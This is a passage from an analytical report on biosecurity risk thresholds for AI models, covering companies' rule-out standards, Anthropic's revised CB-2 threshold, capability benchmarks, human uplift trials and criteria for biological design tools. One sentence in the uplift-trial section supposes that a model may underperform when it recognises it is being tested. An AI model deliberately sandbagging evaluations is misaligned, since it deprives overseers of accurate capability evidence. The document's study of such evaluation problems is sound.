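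OpenAI soon did the same. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* had already told the public to expect models at the High level. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a browser and other software, as High in biology. It did so again with GPT-5 in August, though it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold.

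These decisions reverse the usual burden of proof. A threshold is ordinarily read as requiring a company to add safeguards only once it has evidence that a model has reached it. Under the rule-out standard, the company adds safeguards unless it has good evidence that the model falls short of the threshold, so inconclusive tests lead to restriction instead of an ordinary release.

The two standards differ greatly when tests are weak. Suppose a company finishes testing and believes there is a 30% chance that its model is over the threshold. If its rule is to add safeguards only when it is 90% sure that a model is over the threshold, it releases this one as usual. If its rule is to add them unless it is 95% sure that a model is under the threshold, it adds them to this one. With these invented percentages, the standards lead to opposite decisions for every model with a chance between 5% and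 90%. In biology, where a conclusive experiment may be impossible, that range could include most of the strongest models. The earlier argument about irreversible errors favours the rule-out standard, especially for open weights.

The standard also affects a company's incentive to test well. A developer that must prove danger before restricting a model has little reason to pay for a difficult study, since it can still release the model after a poor one. If it must rule danger out, a poor study forces it to restrict a model that may be harmless and lose customers.

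However, when a company treats a model as High or CB-1 as a precaution, the public doesn't learn whether the model can enable a novice. Later models also tend to keep the label, because a company that can't rule out that one model meets the threshold will find it harder to rule this out for a more capable successor. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026, and Anthropic has continued to treat its leading models as CB-1. Neither threshold specifies a result that would allow the company to remove the safeguards, so vaccine researchers affected by them can't tell what evidence would help their case.

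Companies also reach different verdicts. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold, three months after OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as over a similar one. Gemini may have been less useful to an attacker, or Google may have required stronger evidence or relied on the part of its wording that concerns expected harm. Anterola and colleagues consider the lower thresholds similar enough to harmonise in principle, but they stress that only the wording agrees. The different verdicts suggest that similar wording does little to make companies' judgements consistent.

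### The upper threshold in 2026

OpenAI's published evaluations do not yet explain how it would recognise a Critical model in biology. Anterola and colleagues found that the company's system card for GPT-5.5 presented its biology and cybersecurity tests as a way to rule out Critical capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed in September that Astra met that threshold. By then, OpenAI had tightened internal security around the model and paused work that did not comply. A company can therefore apply the rule-out standard to an upper threshold even when doing so disrupts its own work.

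Anthropic's judgements on CB-2 have been less clear-cut. In its April 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company concluded that the model did not pass CB-2, but criticised its own wording of the threshold. It wrote that if the wording was taken "at face value", Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help to people working on novel weapons. Anthropic called this a very literal reading that did not match the risks its policy was meant to address, and expected to revise the text. It also considered CB-1 too loosely specified for anyone to be sure whether a model passes it.

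Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold on 26 May, saying it wanted "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old text focused on helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while under the new text a model meets the threshold only if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the revision a clarification and denies that it changes the substance.

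Two weeks later the company released Claude Mythos 5 and its general-use version, Claude Fable 5. It treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

That admission suggests the revision did more than clarify the threshold. Under the old wording, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" threat actors make a weapon of the required scale. Mythos 5 would have come close to meeting that description, and may have met it, depending on how destructive the weapons were. Under the new wording, a model can save an expert team a lot of work without reaching CB-2, as long as the team still needs its own best specialists. The new threshold is therefore higher for the kind of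 help Anthropic says Mythos 5 can give.

Anthropic may still have had good reasons for the change. It had announced in April that it would probably change the text, and a threshold that many existing models already meet is useless for deciding what to restrict. Its practice may also be stricter than its wording. In an independent review of the public evidence on the later Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR says the company assesses whether a model can replace expert researchers or "meaningfully accelerate" them. But because Anthropic didn't report the result for Mythos 5 under both definitions, an outsider can't tell how much of the verdict came from the model and how much from the new definition.

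Anthropic also appears to have used a different standard of proof from the one it applied to Opus 4. If it had needed to rule out that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2, a "much less clear" judgement would probably have been a reason to treat the model as over the threshold. Instead, it gave its best judgement. The news site gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement push such judgements towards "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels that would make a company act on weaker evidence. The bias is plausible wherever a company waits for positive proof. More levels would help only if the company could tell them apart, and Anthropic has said it struggles to do this even with CB-1.

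The verdict may matter less in practice than it seems, because Anthropic introduced protections aimed at both thresholds. It has continued to judge its models below CB-2, treating Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 in July, and MCNAIR records the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1. If a company adds safeguards for CB-2 before it believes a model has reached CB-2, users are better protected, but the threshold no longer triggers the protection. The company decides on some other basis, which it has not written down as a rule.

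### Fixed tests or an overall argument

Anthropic's original policy used what Anthropic calls if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain capability level, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. The table of contents of a pre-2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* follows that logic, running from capability thresholds and required safeguards, through a decision on the model's capability, to a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling".

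Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced much of this. The company now publishes Risk Reports covering all its models, arranges external reviews of these reports, and keeps a public list of dated safety goals. The thresholds remain, but the policy no longer names in advance the tests that would show a model has crossed one. According to Anterola and colleagues, a developer should instead make "a compelling argument" that individuals and small teams have not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Readers learn how Anthropic judged a model when the company publishes the model's system card.

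There is a good case for the change because the old method was already failing. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi agreed with Anthropic's decision on that model, released before the new policy, but thought the process behind it was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. Fixed tests lose their value once models score near the top. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model had reached the top of many of them by April. A company that kept using such tests would have to declare every new model dangerous or write new tests each time, and writing new tests would make its advance commitment mean little.

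An overall argument can also reveal problems that no capability test would find. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the Risk Report of August 2026, in which the company disclosed that the filters had not been running on contractors' exchanges with its models for 11 months. Anthropic downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. The failure was in the safeguards, so a policy concerned only with what a model can do might never have recorded it. However, an overall argument is only as good as the company's knowledge of its own systems, and in February that knowledge was incomplete.

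The drawback of the new policy is that nobody outside Anthropic can say in advance what result would make it restrict a model. Under the old policy, a critic could point to a test and a safeguard and ask whether the company had kept its word. Now the critic has to show that the company's argument is unconvincing, and the company decides whether it is. MCNAIR's review shows that outsiders can still do useful work of this kind, but it also found that the assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied heavily on labour-intensive studies, which are difficult for others to repeat.

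In February 2026 Anthropic promised to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways past its filters for chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's public reward scheme together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October, though the company assessed the result itself. The goal is much easier to check than CB-2 because it has a deadline and a stated comparison, but it concerns the strength of a safeguard and doesn't help anyone judge when a model needs one.

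Vagueness is a problem across the industry. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with known methods. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Some had also weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification.

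These scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. The scoring criteria build on earlier work by SaferAI, which also carried out the study. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite, so its first place is for the older policy. The testing organisation METR, in a count cited by Anterola and colleagues, reached a more favourable result. Nine of twelve policies had capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting deployment. The two results are compatible because a company can include both a threshold and a halting condition but word them too loosely to be binding.

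The wording has begun to have legal consequences too. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to apply a particular safeguard after a particular test result than a promise to provide a compelling argument, so a cautious legal department has a reason to prefer the looser text, whatever the safety team thinks.

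Anthropic was probably right to stop basing the outcome on tests that were no longer informative, but it could have kept more that outsiders could check. It could settle the wording of a threshold before it starts testing a model and judge the model by that wording, even if it revises the wording for the next model. It could also state in advance what evidence would change its conclusion and how confident it must be that a model is below the threshold. None of this requires a perfect test. If Anthropic had followed these rules in May 2026, readers would have known whether Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2 as the company had defined it a month earlier.

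## What capability tests can and cannot show

The evidence behind these verdicts ranges from exam questions to eight weeks of laboratory work. A company can give every new model an exam, but a high score is very indirect evidence that the model could help someone cause an outbreak. A laboratory trial provides much more direct evidence but takes far longer. No test can go as far as an actual outbreak, so anyone who relies on a result has to judge how much uncertainty remains.

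Most tests measure the model alone. Measuring uplift takes people, some working with the model and some without it.

### Questions about laboratory work

Several leading companies use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed. It has 279 questions about practical problems in virology experiments. In the hardest format, each question comes with several statements, and test-takers get credit only if they select every true statement and no false ones. Virologists who could look things up but not use AI averaged 22.1%.

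Early in 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to Righetti's post for METR (2026). Anthropic reported a score of 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Mythos Preview scored 57.4% in April 2026, according to *Section 2*.

The strict scoring makes the gap between the model and the experts look wider than it is. Suppose every question had five statements and each judgement was independent. A score of 22% would then mean getting about 74% of the statements right, and a score of 57% would mean getting about 89% right. The model is clearly better than the experts, but scoring 2.6 times as high doesn't mean it has 2.6 times as much knowledge.

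Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. Anterola and colleagues list about 38% for Opus 4.5, nearly ten points below Anthropic's figure. The difference may come from different versions of the test or from different elicitation, which is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the text questions and leaves out the 172 that need an image, so its results aren't directly comparable with scores on the full test.

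Other tests concern faults in experiments. For ProtocolQA, researchers altered or removed individual steps in published laboratory procedures, and the model has to work out what to correct. Opus 4.5 scored 90.7%, above the human baseline. That is close to saturation, the point at which models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart. OpenAI introduced a newer test, TroubleshootingBench, with GPT-5 in August 2025. It targets tacit knowledge, the practical know-how scientists usually pick up at the bench. Anterola and colleagues judged that models had not saturated it, but only OpenAI had used it, so its results could not yet be used to compare models from different companies.

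A test can stop being useful for ruling out danger well before it saturates. Mythos Preview still gets more than 40% of the VCT wrong, so that test isn't saturated. Companies could once take a score below the experts' as some evidence that a model couldn't replace one, but Righetti points out that most biology benchmarks no longer provide that evidence. Even so, outscoring virologists on questions written by virologists doesn't show that a model can replace one, because it may still be of little use to someone who wouldn't know what to ask.

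Expert-level performance has also become a poor threshold for restricting access. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), an open-source programming model scored roughly level with human experts on the text part of the VCT. It did the same on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), a companion test about pathogens that worry biosecurity experts, and other open-source models did as well or better. A company that restricted every model at this level would be withholding capabilities that anyone can get from a downloadable model. These scores also don't show whether the public version of a model would answer a dangerous question, which refusal tests such as BioTIER measure.

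### Design tasks

The CB-2 and Critical thresholds concern new weapons, so Anthropic also tests whether its models can design biological systems. One set of questions from SecureBio covers unusual ways of engineering harmless ones. Biologists with doctorates scored 14% on a sample of the questions. Opus 4.5 scored 52.4% on the full set, and Anthropic reported 60.3% for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company treats these results as a weak signal because nobody knows what score would mean that a model could help develop a weapon. It also worries that if models improve in small steps, it could fail to notice when one crosses a threshold.

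Anthropic tested its models on six computational biology tasks built with the firm Faculty.ai. A score below a set threshold on a task counted as reassurance that the model was not dangerous. Opus 4.5 scored above the threshold on three of the six tasks, and about three months later Opus 4.6 scored above it on all six. After that, the tasks provided no reassurance, but the results did not show that Opus 4.6 was dangerous.

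A newer task, made with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, tests how well a model can predict what a biological sequence does and design new sequences. On average, Mythos Preview outperformed 75% of a comparison group drawn from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, and on the prediction part it outperformed 90%. *Section 2* describes the model as the first to nearly match leading experts.

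This comparison is much more demanding than a multiple-choice score, and the task isn't saturated. Anthropic calls a strong result an early indicator of CB-2 capability that is "necessary but not sufficient". A designed sequence is only a prediction until someone makes and tests it. The task also measures a skill that gene-therapy researchers need, so when a model scores higher, restricting access to it could prevent more harm but would also deprive those researchers of a more useful tool.

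New tests for the upper threshold, CB-2, are developed slowly. When MCNAIR reviewed Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the latest automated CB-2 test it knew of was an RNA design task from May. It urged Anthropic to develop more tests with outside groups and to run larger trials with human participants.

### Trials with people at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants worked on problems from eight sets of questions and tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. For each problem, a participant had either the internet alone or a choice of leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

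Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. With the models, novices' scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the VCT, where experts averaged 22.2%, and from 10.4% to 41.3% on the HPCT, where experts scored 31.0%. On a molecular biology test, novices with the models scored 25.3%, still below the experts' 32.5%.

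The low starting point inflates the ratio, because almost any real help looks very large next to such a low score. With five statements to a question, guessing would score about 3% on the VCT, so the novices without AI may have done little better than chance.

The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of the novices using them. The novices therefore left much of the models' ability unused, so uplift could grow as people learn to use the models, even if the models stayed the same.

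In one long virology task, AI made no clear difference. Novices scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect that AI would otherwise have helped by finding it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence. Still, it suggests that some of the uplift on other tasks came from faster searching, and that someone with more time or a better reading list would gain less.

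Another weakness is that only ten participants, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions, including the virology ones. Some participants in the study had already worked on testing language models, which probably made them better at using one than an ordinary beginner.

In trials, Anthropic asked people with doctoral-level training to write a step-by-step plan for reconstructing a difficult virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude. Deloitte, the consultancy, designed the marking scheme, which gives each plan a score and counts up to 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably make the plan unworkable. Anthropic set two warning thresholds in advance: an average score more than twice the internet-only group's, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures.

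| Model | Average score with the model (maximum 1) | Ratio to the control group | Average critical failures with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and critical failures rose to 6.6. Anterola and colleagues warn that both the ratios' climb towards 2 and their fall may be indistinguishable from noise, because the trials are small and Anthropic published no margins of error for the ratios. A model may also underperform if it recognises that it is being tested.

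Simple arithmetic supports the warning. A ratio of 1.97 implies that the control group for Opus 4.5 averaged about 0.339. If that group had averaged 0.334, the ratio would have reached 2. Small groups can easily differ by more than that through chance. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that an earlier Anthropic trial, in which people drafted plans for acquiring a bioweapon, had 8 to 10 people in each group. It found no such trial at the other six developers it assessed. If the expert trial had ten people in each group and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval around 1.97 would run from about 1.4 to 2.7, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 1.82 or from 2.

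The ratio also doesn't show that the test conditions changed. Anthropic gave both groups four days in the Opus 4.5 trial but two in the Opus 4 trial, and the control group's average rose with the extra time. The ratio increased by 8%, while the gap between the groups widened from about 0.22 to 0.33, an increase of nearly half. If Anthropic had based its threshold on the difference between the groups instead of the ratio, the same results might have looked like a large increase.

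*Section 2* gives an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, which is below 4.5 and would have crossed the line for Opus 4.5 if the marking stayed the same. Even so, no participant produced a complete plan. How often someone makes no critical failures matters more than the average. If the 18 possible failures were independent, the share of plans free of them would rise about eightfold, but only from about 0.1% at an average of 5.8 to about 0.7% at an average of 4.3. In practice, errors tend to cluster in the weaker plans, so the best participants may do considerably better. Anthropic also ran a trial on a catastrophic biology scenario, in which no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

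### Trials in a laboratory

A written plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the practical skills of 153 beginners, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five basic tasks that together model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

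The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher completion rate.

The other measures mostly favoured AI, but not by much. Success in growing cells was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis added after the main result, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a slight hindrance, no effect and more than a doubling.

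So few participants succeeded that the trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A standard formula gives the size such a trial needs. If p₁ is the success rate without AI, p₂ the rate with it and p̄ their average, the number of people in each group is:

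n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a rise from 5% to 10%, p̄ is 0.075 and the two terms in the bracket are 0.730 and 0.312. Squaring their sum gives about 1.086, and dividing that by 0.0025 gives roughly 435 people in each group, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A rise from 20% to 40% is also a doubling, but detecting it would take only 82 people in each group.

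Righetti, a senior author of the trial, puts its cost at $1.9 million. A trial with 870 participants would cost about $11 million at the same rate per person, but the total should be lower because he says most of the costs are fixed. Researchers could also give people more time, so that more of them succeed, or count progress through the steps, as Hong and colleagues did. Partial progress is easier to detect but a less direct measure of whether someone could complete the whole task.

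Zhang's and Hong's teams used models of the same generation, so it is useful to compare their results. AI made novices more than three times as accurate on computer-based tasks, while in the laboratory any benefit was too small or too uncertain to detect in the main result. One reason is that the models made mistakes beginners couldn't catch. In DNA assembly, people with AI placed their first orders sooner, but the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, so they got the right materials at about the same rate as people without AI. Much of the work also depends on seeing how something is done, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

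The AI group may also have used the models badly. Participants had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to a model. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped much. Hong and colleagues allow that benchmarks may exaggerate how useful the models are to beginners, and that their own trial may understate what more practised users could do.

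The trial also omitted some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project from start to finish, so success in the trial was easier than success in a real project. But the study doesn't show how much AI would help an experienced biologist, who can ask better questions and spot a wrong answer.

The trial by Hong and colleagues also tested models from mid-2025, which are no longer the newest. Righetti counted four new frontier models launched while it was running. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic said in August 2026 that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, still ranks the Hong trial among the most rigorous attempts yet to measure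 the risk. Anthropic's trials with Mythos Preview are more recent, but their participants wrote plans and did not carry them out. The company has also funded longer studies of laboratory skills and tacit knowledge. Righetti wants a new laboratory trial about every six months.

### What each result can justify

A company can respond to a result by investigating further, restricting access to the capability as a precaution, or removing an existing restriction. The table gives this reference's own view of how much each kind of evidence can justify.

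| Evidence | If the result is low | If the result is high |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and troubleshooting questions | Some reason not to gate, if the testers made a serious effort at elicitation | A closer look |
| Design tasks | Some reassurance about new weapons | A closer look, or a precautionary gate if the model matches leading specialists |
| Human trials on a computer | Little reassurance unless the trial is large | A precautionary gate |
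| Human trials in a laboratory | Removal of a gate, under strict conditions | A gate based on evidence of real uplift |

A high score on test questions shouldn't be enough to restrict access to a model, since models that anyone can download already match experts on some of them. The company should respond to a high score by running a trial that compares people working with and without AI. If the group with AI writes much better plans, and specialists find few serious errors in the best of them, restricting access as a precaution is reasonable even though nobody has tried the plans in a laboratory.

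The case for acting on incomplete evidence is stronger at the upper thresholds. Righetti expects laboratory trials with expert teams to be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at something new is harder to define. A company that waited for such a trial before restricting help with novel weapons might wait for years. Mythos Preview's result on the Dyno task and its low count of critical failures together justify restricting that kind of help while the company investigates, though they do not prove that the model reached CB-2.

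To justify removing a gate, the top of a trial's interval has to fall below a level of uplift that the company fixed beforehand. A finding of no significant difference is not enough. In the earlier worked example, a gate was worth having once uplift reached about 1.5 times the baseline with one attempt a year, or about six times with one a decade. The interval from Hong and colleagues reaches 2.62 times, so it would support removing the gate if there were one attempt a decade, but not if there were one a year. This comparison also assumes that uplift is the same across a whole attack as on a typical laboratory task.

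Showing that uplift is small can take more people than showing that it is large. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI, and a company will remove its gate only if a trial rules out a rise of five percentage points. If AI makes no difference, the trial needs about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out that rise. If AI raises the success rate to 7%, the trial needs nearly 1,000 in each group. A company whose model helps slightly might therefore never be able to justify removing its gate with a laboratory trial alone, and would have to combine the trial with evidence from later stages or from how vetted users behave.

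The trial must also use models as strong as the restricted one, and participants who have had time to learn to use them. This makes timing difficult, because a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a good trial takes months. Righetti proposes releasing models with the safeguards that existing evidence supports, then tightening them if the next trial reveals a problem. He considers this tolerable where misuse is unlikely in the meantime. For models with open weights, the trial has to come before release.

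## Criteria for specialised biological tools and their training data

The case for testing before release is strongest for models with open weights, and developers publish most biological AI tools that way. But the question sets and trials that companies use on chatbots are of little use for assessing these tools, and the companies' thresholds don't suit them either. Governments and researchers have proposed judging the tools by the computing power used to train them, the dangerous things they can do, or the data they learned from.

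### Why chatbot thresholds fit badly

OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 thresholds concern people with basic training, but protein-design programs mainly help people who are already skilled. A beginner would hardly know what to enter or what to do with the result, so a trial with beginners would probably find no uplift.

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers new weapons, but as currently worded it requires a model that could replace specialists throughout a weapon's development. A program that predicts one property of a virus could not do that, however accurate it was. It would stay below both of Anthropic's thresholds even if it removed the hardest step for a team that had every other skill.

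In the RAND Europe slides *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026) points out that existing governance frameworks rely on refusals and content filters. These suit chatbots, but a biological tool can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one.

The developer could still control who runs the tool, but the developer is often a university laboratory. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, says the laboratory would need servers for outside users, software to connect them, staff to maintain it and a way to decide which applicants to trust. Research grants seldom pay for any of this. A threshold that requires "stronger safeguards" therefore leaves many academics to choose between publishing the tool and withholding it. Rivera concludes that managed access isn't the right control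 for today's tools, partly because nobody has shown clearly enough which threats it would prevent.

A tool's risk can also change after its release if someone connects it to a language model. A developer who judged a program safe because only specialists could operate it might have to revise that judgement if the language model lets non-specialists use it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) already counts parts of automated laboratory workflows as biological tools.

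### Computing power

The US executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to report a model to the Department of Commerce if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order did not restrict who could use the models, and the next administration revoked it in January 2025.

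A developer can estimate the number of training operations before there is a model to test. For the most common type of model, it is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of units of training data. A model with 10 billion parameters that learns from a trillion letters of DNA needs about 6 × 10²² operations, so its developer would not have had to report it. With two trillion letters, it needs about 1.2 × 10²³, and the developer would have had to report it. The total does not depend on whether the letters come from wheat or from human viruses.

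Rivera's main example compares two protein tools. Google DeepMind used about 1.38 × 10²³ operations to train AlphaFold 3, which put it above the order's threshold. Training RFdiffusion took about 2.14 × 10²⁰, roughly 470 times less than the threshold. Rivera considers designing new proteins, as RFdiffusion does, potentially more hazardous than predicting structures, so the threshold excluded the more worrying of the two tools. AlphaFold 3 might also have fallen outside the order despite its compute, because it learned largely from structures and the order referred to sequences.

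Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because any threshold low enough to cover RFdiffusion would also cover AlphaFold 3 and many other tools that nobody worries about. Rivera gives another example from ProteinGym, a public set of tests that includes predicting the effects of mutations. GEMME, a program with a handful of parameters, ranked tenth of the 72 models scored on one part of it, ahead of some much larger models.

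Some large models did exceed the threshold, including ESM3 and Evo 2, according to Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (May 2025). But the developers of both had already chosen to exclude viral data from the versions they published, so the rule would have drawn attention to people who were already taking precautions.

GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* is less dismissive than Rivera and treats how well computing power tracks the abilities of biological tools as an open question. A few counterexamples can't settle that question, but they show that a government relying on a compute threshold alone would miss some of the tools it most wants to know about. The threshold is more useful for large, general biological models, whose abilities even their developers may not foresee.

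### Capabilities of concern

Pannu and colleagues' 2024 preprint, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, starts from what biologists already consider dangerous. It takes seven categories from US policy on dual-use research and gives examples of AI abilities for each. For evading immunity, an example is designing virus variants that existing vaccines or past infection would not stop. For host range, an example is designing changes that would let an animal virus infect people. The seven categories closely match the outcomes in the US government's 2026 policy on dangerous research.

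The categories describe outcomes and name no pathogens, like the Fink report's experiments of concern. Pannu and colleagues would first test for abilities that could lead to a pandemic in people, or to similar outbreaks in animals or plants. A protein-design tool that could produce a new toxin would therefore be a lower priority, since the toxin would not spread, although the tool might be easier to misuse.

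When the 2025 paper appeared, generating virus variants that can evade immunity was the only one of its examples that had been fully achieved and scientifically validated. Vaccine developers also want this ability, so that they can prepare for variants before those variants spread. A threshold based on this ability would restrict a tool just as it became useful for vaccines.

Pannu and colleagues also want each capability to have a test, a threshold set in advance and an action to take when a model reaches that threshold, but they don't propose any thresholds. For a biological tool, the test would be a computing task instead of written questions. The developers of Evo 2, for example, adapted ProteinGym as a biosecurity test. Tests like this often report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks a set of mutations in the same order as laboratory experiments do, and about 0 if its ranking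 is no better than chance. Rivera finds such scores hard to translate into risk, because a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 doesn't show how much closer anyone is to a working design.

The share of a tool's designs that work would be more informative. Suppose 1 in 1,000 designs works, and someone can make and test 100 of them. If the designs succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is about 10%. If a better tool raises the rate to 1 in 100, the chance rises to 63%. This increase is an estimate of uplift at one stage of an attack, which is an input to the calculation of expected harm.

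Measuring that share requires making the designs, so it can't be done for dangerous ones. The US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which use a safer task that requires the same ability. A proxy is useful only if success at the safer task predicts success at the dangerous one, and confirming that directly would mean doing the dangerous task. Pannu and colleagues knew of no published independent biosecurity assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures.

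Rivera proposes another kind of test, modelled on the uplift trials for chatbots, to find out whether a tool would help a non-expert design hazardous molecules. This test would be useful for tools with a chatbot attached. Trials of other tools would need experts, who are most likely to benefit from them.

### The Global Risk Index

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe applied a capability criterion to existing tools in their September 2025 Global Risk Index. As Zakaria describes it, the team defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, viral vector design, vaccine design and experiment planning. They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and narrowed them down to 57 at the frontier. They then assessed the 57 for misuse-relevant abilities, maturity and availability, and combined the results into one score.

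RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the number of tools in the upper two bands, and subtracting that from the total gives the number of remaining tools.

| Band | Tools | Share of the 57 | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action after assessing the tool individually |
| Remaining tools | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

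These shares cover only the 57 tools that the team picked because they were at the frontier, about 5% of those it found, so they don't describe biological tools in general. Chan and colleagues describe 61.5% of the risky tools as fully open-source. That is eight of the 13 red tools, so one tool more or fewer would shift the figure by nearly eight percentage points. Restricting access to the existing versions of those eight would come too late, so controls could only cover later versions.

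The score combines a tool's capability with its availability, which a developer needs to consider separately. Availability affects how much harm a tool might do, so it makes sense to include it when ranking tools already in use. But a developer deciding whether to publish a tool is deciding how available it will be. If availability raises the score, a powerful tool could rate lower because its developer hasn't released it yet. That developer should look at the capability rating alone, or compare the combined score under each release option.

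The team built the index to help choose which tools to examine more closely, so a red rating is a reason to test a tool but doesn't show that access should be restricted. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) uses risk levels to decide how a developer should manage access.

The ratings also go out of date quickly, because most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is now building an observatory that will search for new tools and update its ratings continuously. A language model will read each tool's technical description and do some of the initial screening, and experts will then review the tools that matter most. This should let RAND cover far more than 57 tools, but a developer who left a worrying use out of the description would be harder to catch. RAND also plans a calculator that will estimate a model's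 risk from the features and release plans that developers enter. It stresses that the result will not certify a tool as safe.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Controlling a tool's training data may be easier than testing what the tool has learned. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from them. These levels don't correspond to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name. The table describes them in general terms.

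| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
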